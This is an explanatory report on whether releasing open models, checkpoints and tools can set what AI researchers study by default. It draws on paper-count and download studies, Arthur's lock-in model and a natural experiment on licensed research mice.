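# Open model and tool releases as a way to set what AI researchers study by default

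## What does it mean for a release to set a research default?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and much of the academic research on them uses models that a company, nonprofit or university has released for others to download. A research community's research substrate is the set of models, architectures and tools it uses to run experiments. The default substrate is whatever a project uses when it gives no reason to choose something else. A release can set that default, deliberately or not. People who worry about AI safety might therefore release a model of the kind they would like to see built, hoping that researchers will study it and that the leading developers will eventually build something similar.

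A doctoral student with a single graphics processor (GPU) who wants to find out how a language model learns grammar can't afford to train a large model from scratch. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), says that training a model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. So the student has to start from somebody else's model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than two million, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

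Memory limits which models a researcher can use. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes to load, and a 70-billion-parameter one needs 140. A 24-gigabyte card can hold the smaller model, but not the larger one without heavy compression. Software narrows the choice further. Libraries such as *transformers* run many architectures with the same few lines of code, but a student who picks a model they don't support must write that code alone. In *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) advise their colleagues to start with smaller, open models.

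Published studies show the same narrowing. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares a language model at different stages of its training with recordings of human brains. The researchers chose the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 as their main model because they knew of no better open-weight model under 10 billion parameters with enough saved stages of training. They used ten of those stages and repeated the work on two models from Pythia, an older suite by the nonprofit group EleutherAI. They had a reason for their choice, but they had few candidates because few developers had released what the question needed. Often researchers give no reason for their choice. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write that the choice of model is "often left uninterrogated",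 and strictly speaking, only these unexamined choices are made by default.

### What a release contains

Developers of closed models such as Claude or GPT offer access through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text and receive text back. Michaelov and colleagues describe the problems this causes for research. The developer can change the model without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. The developer can also withdraw a version, after which nobody can repeat experiments on it. Hidden instructions, filters and web search may sit between the user and the model, so a researcher cannot tell which part produced the behaviour. An API also returns only a small part of what the model computed. For example, a researcher studying grammar may want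 to compare the probability of a correct sentence with that of a slightly altered, incorrect one, which requires the full set of output probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has supplied those since the early, now retired, GPT-3 and Jurassic-1.

**Weights** are the parameters a model learned in training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds information about its data and training. A downloaded copy stays fixed, and its user can see its full output probabilities and read or alter its internal state. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) collected 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed access to weights. About 67% of the papers involved fine-tuning a model, which means training it further for some task, while 27% involved examining its internals and 27% involved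 compressing it. In a comparison set of 137 papers on closed models, researchers did almost nothing except send prompts. Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompt an open model, so their percentages describe only work that depends on weights.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation. (Some researchers use the word for any study of why a model behaves as it does.) Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, but the weights are not always enough, because many questions are about how the model came to be the way it is.

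**Checkpoints** are copies of a model's weights saved at particular points in training. A student with only the final checkpoint can establish that the model handles grammar, but needs a series of them to see when that ability appeared and whether it came suddenly.

**Training data** lets a researcher check whether a model was trained on the test questions. The lack of such data has become a practical problem in reinforcement learning, where a developer improves a model by rewarding good answers. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open work on reinforcement learning had started from models with undisclosed training data, so an apparent gain might come from test questions that were already in that data.

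**Training code** lets researchers rerun part of a model's training with something changed. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of a model's training with most pronouns switched to feminine forms, and measured how much its gender bias fell. This kind of experiment needs the training data, a checkpoint to start from and the code.

**Tools** may come with a model or follow later from other groups. An important one for interpretability is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activations (the lists of numbers it computes between input and output) as a few active features, ideally ones a person can name, such as "legal text" or "a question in French". It turns an activation vector *x* into a longer list of feature strengths *f*, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from *f*. Training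 commonly minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁, where the first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. A sparse autoencoder normally works for only one place in one model, so anyone who switches to another model must train new ones or find ones that others have trained. This gives an advantage to model families that already have a set.

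### From open-weight to fully open

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of openness, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are free of restrictions. Four families span the part of this range that matters to researchers.

| Family | Weights | Training data | Training code | Saved versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
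| Llama (Meta) | Yes, under Meta's own licence | General description only | No, only code to run the model | Base and post-trained models |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | Yes | Most of it | Yes | Base and post-trained models |
| OLMo (Ai2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Checkpoints from every stage |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | Yes | Yes, with its exact order | Yes | 154 checkpoints per model |

Llama is the standard example of a model with open weights but little else open. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project that compares releases, criticises it for this and calls the weights "the most inscrutable component". *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) notes that Meta's newer open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, also has a custom licence with conditions on its use.

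OLMo and Pythia are fully open models, with weights, training data and training code all public. Nemotron falls between them and Llama, but much closer to them. NVIDIA (2025) promised to release all the data it had the right to redistribute, which is not all the data it used. The remaining gap is small on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, which awards up to 18 points and converts the total to a score out of 100. Olmo 3 scores 89 and the recent Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scores 83, a difference of one point before conversion. Nemotron loses that point because NVIDIA shares a substantial part of its data rather than all of it. The index also gives points for commercial licensing, which matters little to a student, so the scores are at best a rough guide to scientific usefulness.

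A fully open model can perform well. Ettinger and colleagues report that the fully open Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 80.6% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and that Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 80.8%. Alibaba has since released newer models, but being one generation behind hardly matters for many research questions.

### Family, architecture and recipe

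People who call a model the standard one to study may mean any of three things, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to change what gets built.

The most visible default is the *model family*, a developer's line of related models, such as Llama or Qwen. A field can change its default family without changing much else. Pythia, Llama and the early Qwen models are all decoder-only transformers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two parts, or sub-layers. An attention mechanism lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. "Decoder-only" means that each position can draw only on what came before it, which suits a model that writes by predicting the next token. Families differ mostly in details. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) compares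 several of them and notes that Pythia rescales its activations before each sub-layer, while OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 do so afterwards to keep large training runs stable. Such differences can cause problems for a tool, but the models are still of the same kind.

*Architecture*, the structure of the network itself, is a separate matter. In an ordinary transformer, attention uses all the earlier text, so the memory it needs grows as the text gets longer. Nemotron 3 replaces most of its attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry forward a summary of fixed size. NVIDIA chose this hybrid for speed and reports 3.3 times the output rate of a similarly sized Qwen model on one typical workload. If researchers studied such hybrids by default, they would have to rework methods that assume attention in every block. *SwaFlow* (2026) departs further from common practice with a suite of flow language models,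 which produce text by gradually transforming noise. It includes checkpoints, data order and code so that others can study these models as closely as they study transformers.

The third thing a release can standardise is the *training recipe*, meaning the data, stages and methods, which are easy to reuse on other models. Ai2 published a recipe called Tülu 3 for turning a raw model into a chat model, and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1. Its main stages are training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. OLMo models go through much the same sequence, so *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) could compare the two families using the models saved after each stage. NVIDIA trained its hybrid with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method already widely used on ordinary transformers. *SwaFlow* reuses data in a similar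 way, training its unusual models on the corpus that Ai2 assembled for Olmo 3.

A safety-motivated group, meaning a lab team, nonprofit, company or funder that releases something partly to make AI safer or easier to understand, therefore has to know which of these it is trying to change. Suppose it releases an excellent, fully documented transformer and everybody adopts it. Research may well improve because the data and checkpoints are available, but the field would still be studying the same architecture. A group that favours a different design, such as a model that is interpretable by design (trained under constraints meant to make its computation readable), needs to change the architecture or recipe, and winning users for its model family is only a means to that.

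### From a release to what developers build

The strategy of using releases this way depends on three steps. A release changes what researchers study. Their research then produces knowledge, tools and trained people that favour the design, and these change what the leading developers build.

The reasoning has a precedent in ordinary software. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, cites an observation that large technology companies once fought open-source software but later embraced it because it let them set development standards while outsiders contributed free labour. NTIA thinks something similar may happen with AI. The parallel is inexact because a company that releases its own design can put outsiders' improvements straight into its products, while a nonprofit with a safer design has the less direct task of influencing somebody else's products.

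Any one link can fail on its own. Researchers may ignore the release because it doesn't fit on their hardware, their software doesn't support it, or they want results comparable with earlier papers that used a different model. With two million models available, researchers usually ignore a new one.

A release can also attract a lot of study without giving its design any advantage. Researchers might use it because the checkpoints are convenient and learn things that apply equally to every transformer. They might study an unusual architecture and conclude that it is worse. Or they might build tools that help the field but work just as well on the design the releasing group hoped to displace.

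Developers may still pass over a design that has a large literature, good tools and many trained people. They choose architectures for their own reasons, such as speed in NVIDIA's case, and a design that performs worse, or needs more computing power to perform as well, starts at a disadvantage. Even popular research can go largely unused in practice. More than a quarter of the papers that Miller and colleagues collected examined the inside of a model, yet Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that interpretability methods had seen little use in production systems.

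## Which models do researchers study now?

Researchers name the models they use in their papers, so others can track the first step of the strategy, from a release to what people study, by counting those mentions. For *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched about 21 million full-text scientific articles, dated up to June 2026, for language models that the researchers had used.

A model's name can appear in a paper whose authors didn't use the model. SOLAR is a language model, but in most papers "solar" refers to energy from the sun. Llama may come up only because an earlier study used it. To filter out such cases, Dunivin first used a dictionary of 98 model families to find possible names in 339,787 papers. For ambiguous names, such as SOLAR and Gemini, a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) then identified which passages were about the language model,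 which left 220,844 papers. A second classifier identified the models that a paper's own authors had trained, tested or otherwise worked with, rather than merely mentioned, which left 178,531. A third removed passages in which authors disclose, for instance, that they used ChatGPT to polish their English. After Dunivin dropped papers from before 2023 and those without a usable date, 157,446 remained.

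The classifiers make mistakes. Dunivin trained the one that detects use on passages labelled by a DeepSeek model, and its labels matched that model's on 89% of the passages it hadn't seen. Dunivin had checked the DeepSeek model against 150 hand-coded passages. During training, Dunivin also hid the name of the model in question, so that the classifier couldn't learn that papers mentioning a famous model have usually used it. But a family counts as used if even one passage in a paper is classified as use, so a long discussion of earlier work can produce a false positive in several places. This probably inflates the number of families per paper a little, though it seems unlikely to produce gaps as wide as the one between Qwen and Llama.

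### One family or several

Of the 157,446 papers, 63,172 (40.1%) used a single model family and 94,274 used two or more. Dunivin separates the two groups because authors who use one family must pick it over the others, while authors who compare several include whichever ones a good comparison seems to need. Dunivin treats single-family and multi-family papers as rough proxies for applied work and research on AI itself, respectively.

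These are the shares for January to June 2026, when there were 16,125 single-family papers and 29,000 multi-family ones:

| Family | Share of single-family papers | Share of multi-family papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, proprietary) | 44.2% | 64.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemini (Google, proprietary) | 6.2% | 32.9% |
| Claude (Anthropic, proprietary) | 4.0% | 24.4% |
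| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI, open-weight) | 0.7% | 6.4% |

GPT still leads, but its share of single-family papers has fallen from 80.9% in 2023. Most of the other families in the table are open-weight. In the first half of 2026, Qwen was used in 3,544 of the 16,125 single-family papers, which is the 22.0% shown in the table. Of those 16,125 papers, 7,097 used an open-weight family, and Qwen's share of these was 49.9%. This second figure is more useful for research that needs weights. Llama's share of the open-weight papers was 19.5%.

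The multi-family shares add up to more than 100% because these papers used about 3.5 families each. Qwen's 62.1% share means that researchers now commonly include it in comparisons, nearly as often as GPT, not that most of them chose it as their main model. Qwen appears in about 2.6 times as many single-family papers as Llama, but only 1.5 times as many multi-family papers. A model can apparently stay in comparisons for some time after fewer researchers choose it on its own, although Llama's multi-family share has also dropped, from 58.7% in 2024.

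These figures are an imperfect measure of what AI researchers study, because Dunivin counts a model as used whether it is the object of the research or an instrument. A hospital team that uses GPT to sort patient notes counts the same as a team that examines Qwen's internals to learn how it does arithmetic. Among single-family papers, only 55.9% are mainly about computer science and 12.3% are mainly about medicine, so many of them use language models to study something else. Multi-family papers are closer to AI research, with 70.9% in computer science, but this group also includes papers that fine-tune Qwen and use GPT only to grade the answers.

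The other weakness is that the data don't record whether authors gave a reason for their choice. The Qwen family accounts for half of all open-weight selections. A strong default could produce that share, but so could thousands of authors each comparing the options and concluding that Qwen was best.

### Who chooses Qwen

Dunivin also found that papers with an author at a Chinese institution had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model as papers with no visible link to China, after adjusting for publication date and research field. The comparison covered 48,129 single-family papers with enough information about the first or last author. If, for example, a quarter of the papers without a link to China used open-weight models, their odds would be one to three. Multiplying those odds by 2.23 would give a probability of about 43% for the Chinese papers, whereas multiplying the probability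 itself would wrongly give 56%.

Almost all of this difference comes from Chinese models. Dunivin estimates that in 2026, after the same kind of adjustment, 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9.2% of papers with no link to China. For other open-weight families the figures were 15.0% and 18.5%, so researchers at Chinese institutions were, if anything, slightly less likely to use them.

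Dunivin concludes that the growth of open-weight models in science is not a general turn towards open science. If openness itself had attracted researchers in China, they should also have chosen Llama or Gemma more often than researchers elsewhere did. This is a good argument about the gap between China and elsewhere, but a weaker one about researchers in general, because somebody who needs weights and chooses Qwen as the best model that provides them would appear in the data as a user of a Chinese model. Dunivin says the study cannot identify motives or separate the effects of performance, price, language, access and institutional support.

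The data on institutions are also sparse for the most relevant papers. Dunivin could find an author's country for 77.1% of single-family papers overall, but for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen. In 2026 the country was missing more often for authors with Chinese names than for others, so the true gap may well be larger than the estimate, though nobody can tell from these records by how much.

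### What researchers do with the weights

Miller and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read papers to find out why a researcher would need an open model, which counting model families doesn't show. They picked eight open-weight families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and for each one went through up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. From these 557 papers, they arrived at their set of 258 (242 without duplicates).

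They sorted the uses into seven categories. Besides fine-tuning, examination and compression, there were four less common ones:

- Some 16% of the papers modified a model in another way, such as changing its attention mechanism to make it faster or to let it handle longer texts.
- About 8% continued a model's pretraining on a large body of new text, for instance to teach Llama 2 medicine.
- Another 8% combined models, by merging the weights of two of them or by connecting a language model to one that processes images.
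- Three papers measured how well models run on particular hardware, such as phones.

Developers of closed models could in principle allow more of this than they do. Miller and colleagues report that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted up to 512 megabytes of data and provided a few measures of how training was going, but did not show what had changed inside the model. They found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, and only by searching for them specifically.

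The paper counts in this sample are not a reliable measure of each model family's popularity. Mistral's first models account for 66 of the 258 papers and the first two generations of Qwen for 17, but Miller and colleagues chose the families, partly for their downloads and leaderboard positions, capped the number of papers for each and stopped at 2024. None of the eight families has public training data, so the categories leave out experiments that are possible only with a fully open model such as Pythia or OLMo.

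Nearly 90% of the papers in the sample had authors at academic institutions and about half had authors at companies, so a model family that both groups can use has a much larger potential audience than one aimed at students. Methods can also outlast the models on which researchers first tried them. In 2022 university researchers demonstrated a faster way of computing attention on GPT-2, then three years old, and at least seven other papers in the sample went on to use the method. This is only partly good for a group that releases a model to promote its design, because researchers may apply the useful part of the work to other people's models.

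### Why downloads are a poor substitute

Counting papers is slow, and developers who want to show that a release has succeeded usually point to downloads instead. The most careful work on downloads is *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and records each model's total daily. It also counts derivatives, which are models made by further training or adapting a released one, using the Hugging Face label that names the parent model. To keep out junk, it ignores derivatives with five downloads or fewer, and it also leaves out copies that were only repackaged to run on a personal computer.

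On both measures Qwen leads Llama, as it does in Dunivin's papers, but the size of the lead varies a great deal:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-family papers, January–June 2026 | 22.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| Multi-family papers, January–June 2026 | 62.1% | 41.3% | 1.5 |
| Total downloads by March 2026 | 942 million | 476 million | 2.0 |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | 69% | 11% | 6.3 |

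Part of the reason is that total downloads include years when Llama was ahead, while the figure for derivatives covers a single month. The measures also count different things. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A software company may fetch the same tiny model every time it tests a change to its code, which can mean thousands of downloads and no research. A university may download a large model once, store it on a shared cluster and use it for ten papers. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems, and add that some users get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

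Automatic downloads are especially common for small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for roughly three quarters of downloads in the data. Pythia-160M, one of the smallest models in EleutherAI's suite, had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, which put it eighth among models under a billion parameters. Some of those downloads were certainly for experiments, but there is no way to tell how many.

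Lambert and Brand also suspect that the distortion is worse for unusual architectures, because programmers may use one small model of a new type to test whether their software supports that type. If someone releases a model to promote a new architecture, tens of thousands of downloads in the first month might mean that researchers are interested, or only that a few software libraries have added the model to their automated tests.

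Derivatives are probably a better guide, since someone has to do something with the model to make one. But many of their makers are hobbyists or companies, and research that only examines a model may produce no derivative at all. The counts also include some spam, and Lambert and Brand attribute an odd spike in June 2024 mostly to spam that their filter missed.

They argue that these flaws matter less than one might think because other available usage data show the same trends. This seems broadly right, since every measure has Qwen ahead of Llama, but the trends differ in some important cases. On OpenRouter, a service through which customers pay to run models, Llama's share of the text processed by the most popular open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by that August. OpenRouter reported only the top ten models each month, so the figures may miss some use of Llama, but paying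 customers had largely stopped using it. Llama still appeared in 41.3% of multi-family papers in 2026.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS shows the opposite pattern, with many downloads and few papers. To compare models of different sizes, Lambert and Brand use what they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) / *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

Here *D* is the number of downloads that model *m* has had *t* days after its release, and *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest download count among the leading models in the same size class *b* at the same age. A score above 1 therefore means that a model has exceeded the target for its size. The 120-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS scored 19.2 after a week and 20.3 after 180 days. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as the next model in its class.

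In Dunivin's data, GPT-OSS in all its sizes appears in 105 of the 16,125 single-family papers, or 0.7%. Some of the discrepancy must be due to delay, since OpenAI released the models in August 2025 and papers take months to write and publish. Dunivin expects their share to grow. The metric also compares GPT-OSS with other very large models, which few academics can run, so a model can be far ahead of others its size and still be rare in research. Many of the people downloading it may also be building products. The data don't show how much each of these factors contributes, but a safety-motivated group that judged its success by downloads could greatly misjudge its influence on research.

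### The default in interpretability

Interpretability is the part of this research most relevant to AI safety, but the evidence on which models its researchers study is much poorer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with nearly thirty authors from companies, universities and nonprofits, write that the vast majority of work in the field has focused on "just three model families". They use "family" to mean a broad type of model, rather than a single line such as Llama or Qwen. The three are convolutional image models, which scan a picture with small filters, BERT-style text models, which read a passage in both directions, and GPT-style decoder-only text models.

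Llama and the early Qwen models fall in the GPT group, and BERT is also a transformer. The claim therefore amounts to saying that interpretability researchers who work on language study little besides the transformer architecture.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) come to much the same view in a newer review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They write that researchers have developed and tested the field's methods predominantly on transformers that generate text one token at a time. The exceptions are few enough that the review names most of them in a sentence or two. Several groups, for example, have adapted techniques for steering models or editing their knowledge to work on Mamba and on RWKV, a similar design. The results have been mixed, and how far findings transfer is a separate question.

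Both statements are judgements by people who know the literature well, not counts. The only count of interpretability papers that comes close measures the models' performance instead. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) recorded the largest open-weight model used in each of 184 papers from an earlier survey, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% covered only models that scored below 40%, even though much better open-weight models were available by then. The researchers suggest that this was partly because large models are difficult to run.

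This is good evidence that interpretability researchers defaulted to small, weak models, at least until 2024. It doesn't measure how many studied transformers, because the sample excludes papers that dealt only with other architectures. Small models have become much more capable since then, so the 60.6% figure is probably out of date.

We found no newer count of interpretability papers by model or by architecture, so the share that study each architecture remains unmeasured. Few people would dispute that the default is the transformer, but a field in which 85% of papers study transformers differs greatly in practice from one in which 99% do. Without a baseline, a group that releases a different architecture cannot show that it has changed that share.

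Dunivin's shares don't show which architectures researchers study, because they count papers by model family, and a family may contain several architectures. A Qwen paper, for example, may be about a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing each token, or a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative blocks. Barez and colleagues point out that this routing complicates a standard interpretability experiment. If a researcher alters an activation in one layer, later layers may select different blocks, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the output.

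Somebody could still build a rough count from Dunivin's work. The public data include all 3.6 million places where the dictionary found a possible model name. Where authors gave a specific version, such as Qwen3-8B, they could look up its architecture, then pick out the interpretability papers by topic. Papers where authors wrote only "Qwen" would need a separate category, and there may be a lot of them.

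## Do open releases cause the research that follows them?

Qwen accounts for about half of recent papers that use open-weight models from only one family, but that share doesn't measure how much research Alibaba caused by releasing it. Suppose a company releases a model's weights, and 500 papers use the model over the next two years. Without the release, some of the authors would have studied the same question with another open model, others would have used this one through an API, and a few would have worked on something else. The release may have changed little about the first group's research except which model they used.

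Counting papers can't show whether a release caused the research that followed it, because a good model attracts both downloads and papers, and developers prefer to release the kinds of model that people already want. The ideal experiment would take pairs of equally good models and release one of each pair at random, but no developer is likely to do this. The closest substitutes are studies in biology that measure how much extra research followed when outside events opened up access to some research materials but not to similar ones. Whether a lead in popularity then lasts is a separate question, and economists have a well-known model of it.

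### How an early lead can become a default

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) modelled a contest between two technologies that both become more useful as more people adopt them. The model is best known from his 1989 article. Arthur was thinking of choices such as petrol or steam engines for cars, but the model could equally apply to researchers choosing between two language model designs. Earlier adopters would help them by leaving behind working code, tools, results for comparison, and reviewers who don't expect the choice of design to be justified.

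Researchers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each takes whichever design has the higher payoff at that moment. Half of them have a natural preference for design A and half for design B. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives numbers adapted from Arthur's article: a researcher's favourite is worth 10 points, the other design is worth 8, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1. If *a* researchers have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the payoffs are:

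| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who prefers A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| Researcher who prefers B | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first everyone follows their own taste. With 50 users of A and 35 of B, a researcher who prefers B gets 13 points from A and 13.5 from B, so still picks B. With 60 users of A and 35 of B, the same researcher gets 14 from A and 13.5 from B, and switches. In general this happens when

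8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*b*, or *a* − *b* > 20.

Each choice raises or lowers A's lead over B by one, with equal probability, until one design is more than 20 users ahead, which takes about 440 choices on average. From then on, researchers of both kinds choose the leading design, and the other never gets another user. Economists call this lock-in. Even someone who knew everything about both designs and both kinds of researcher couldn't predict which design would win.

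Small advantages matter a great deal early on. If A begins with ten users, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 74%. (The first to lead by 21 wins, and a random walk that starts at 10 reaches +21 before −21 with probability 31/42.) Once A leads by more than 30, giving B ten extra users doesn't change the outcome.

Now suppose a new design with no users arrives when the established one has 200. Those users add 20 points to the established design's value, so a researcher will choose the new design only if they rate it more than 20 points higher on its own merits. Someone who rates the old design at 10 would have to rate the new one at over 30. Each researcher's ratings of the two original designs differed by only 2 points.

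Arthur also considered technologies that improve at different rates, which is closer to what a safety-motivated group might hope for. In Puffert's version, A is worth 10 points to everyone plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth only 4 points plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. B would be the better technology with more than 30 adopters, but it never gets any, because the first person chooses A and so does everyone after.

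A sponsor could change this by paying people to use B. On these numbers, the sponsor would have to pay the first 20 adopters a total of a little over 63 points before others chose B without being paid. If A already had 200 users, the sponsor would have to pay 87 people a total of about 1,140 points, even if nobody else chose A in the meantime. Arthur likewise concludes that a small government subsidy will not bring back a technology that has lost, but that a large one can drive out the winner.

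### What the model leaves out

Arthur stated several simplifying assumptions. Adopters can't delay their choice, never switch afterwards, and consider only today's payoff. Nobody owns, prices or promotes either technology.

Researchers don't live under such strict rules. They can often try a second model in an afternoon, and more than half of the papers in Dunivin's data use several families. The lock-in model therefore poorly describes competition between families with similar architectures. A new transformer can use most of the software and methods that people wrote for earlier ones, so it inherits much of the 0.1 per user, while an unusual architecture inherits less. If lock-in exists in this field, it is more likely to protect the transformer architecture than any one company's models.

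The benefit of extra users also can't grow forever. A tenth tutorial helps less than the first, and a hundredth probably doesn't help at all. If the benefit stops growing after 50 users, the established design has an advantage of at most 5 points, even with 5,000 users, and any newcomer more than 5 points better can displace it. Arthur notes that if returns level off, two technologies may share the market.

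Popularity may even put some researchers off. They get credit for being first, which is harder on a model that hundreds of others are already examining. In Arthur's model, technologies that become less attractive as more people use them end up splitting the market, because people move to whichever has fallen behind. Shared tools probably draw researchers to the same models, while the search for something new leads some of them to study others.

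In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of lock-in stories, object mainly to those stories' assumptions about foresight and ownership. If people can see that a technology will be better once enough of them use it, and expect others to see this too, they can all choose it from the start. Its owner could also offer it cheaply to early users and recover the money from later ones. An inferior technology can beat a known and affordable alternative only if someone knows the alternative is better but nobody finds a way to profit from that knowledge, and they think this combination is rare.

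Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that people often call path dependence. An early choice may have lasting effects without doing harm. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Or it may be a mistake that people could have avoided, or could now correct for a net gain. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are common, but say that people often present evidence for them as evidence for the third.

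Their main example is the contest between Betamax and VHS video recorders. Sony brought out Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977. They could record for four hours, twice as long as Sony's, and within months they were outselling Betamax. Sony had lost its early lead to a product that people preferred. The typewriter keyboard is also a weaker case for lock-in than its fame suggests. The economist Paul David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on the rival Dvorak layout recovered the cost within ten days. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%.

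Puffert, who defends the idea of path dependence, replies that most of the interesting cases involve poor foresight, so it hardly matters that well-informed people would have avoided them. One of his examples is the light-water nuclear reactor, which engineers adapted from submarines and governments rushed into civilian use during the Cold War for political reasons. Experience with the design then made it the sensible choice for later reactors. Some of the alternatives might have been better if engineers had put as much work into them, but no one can be sure because they didn't. Similarly, the present performance of a model that is interpretable by design is a poor guide to how it would perform after a decade of the work that transformers have had.

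For a safety-motivated group, the argument about ownership matters most. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on an owner who can lose money on early users and make it back later. A group that gives its design away has no later customers to charge, and much of the benefit of safer AI would go to people who never choose an architecture. So even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about video recorders, a better design could fail because no one has a reason to pay for its early years. A philanthropic or government funder could pay for early adoption, but couldn't expect to get the money back.

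### What happened when mice became available

Arthur's model can explain why a default lasts, but it doesn't measure how much research a release causes. The best study of this is about laboratory mice. In the 1980s biologists learned to alter mouse genes precisely, and the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two of the methods. One produces Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can switch a chosen gene on or off in a particular tissue. The other produces Onco mice, which carry genes that cause cancer.

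A scientist who had made such a mouse could share it only if both sides signed DuPont's licence, paid a fee and reported to the company each year on their experiments. They also had to give DuPont rights over any resulting commercial product. Academics protested for years. In July 1998 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an agreement with DuPont that made Cre-lox mice available for non-profit research under a simple free licence, and a similar agreement for Onco mice followed a year later. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit that breeds and distributes research mice, could now supply both kinds.

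Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2008), in *Of Mice and Academics*, recognized that the agreements came close to an ideal experiment. The mice hadn't changed, and scientists had already described them in journal articles, so it was possible to compare how often other papers cited those articles before and after the agreements. Most researchers outside the negotiations hadn't expected the change and had little chance to plan for it.

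The sample has 2,223 papers from 1992 to 1998 that introduced 2,638 new mice. The agreements covered 52 Cre-lox and 160 Onco mice. The comparison group was 2,171 mice made by other methods, mostly by deleting a gene, and 255 with natural mutations. Murray and colleagues collected all 525,865 citations to these papers up to 2006. They used a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in citations to the comparison papers from the change in citations to the affected papers over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole field, such as growing interest in mouse genetics. They also allowed for each paper's usual citation rate, its age and the calendar year, and treated the first two years separately because new research takes time to appear.

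After the agreements, papers on the affected mice received 24% more citations a year than they otherwise would have. The increase was 17% up to 2003 and 34.5% from 2004 to 2006. Murray and colleagues interpret this growth as positive feedback, in which the first new papers drew attention to the mice and led to more papers. That would fit Arthur's model, although slow projects that began in 1999 and finished years later would produce a similar pattern.

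The effect was larger for Cre-lox mice (32%) than for Onco mice (21%). The agreement probably changed less for Onco mice because the Jackson Laboratory's director had already said in 1992 that he would hand them out without a licence, and some researchers had taken up the offer.

### More research, and more varied research

A release could produce more of the same work. To check, Murray and colleagues split the citations by whether the author, institution, journal or keyword had been linked to that mouse before. The keywords came from a cataloguing service, so authors couldn't choose them to make their work look original.

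| What they compared | Increase where new to the mouse | Increase where already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior authors | 28% | 11% |
| Institutions | 22.5% | 16.3% |
| Journals | 26% | 13% |
| Keywords | 26% | None detected |

The most striking result is that only new keywords became more common. If existing lines of research had merely grown, old keywords should have become more common too. New keywords normally appear less and less often as a paper gets older, because later work covers similar ground. A chart by the American Economic Association, based on the study's data, shows that papers on the affected mice broke this pattern and got what the association calls a "second life".

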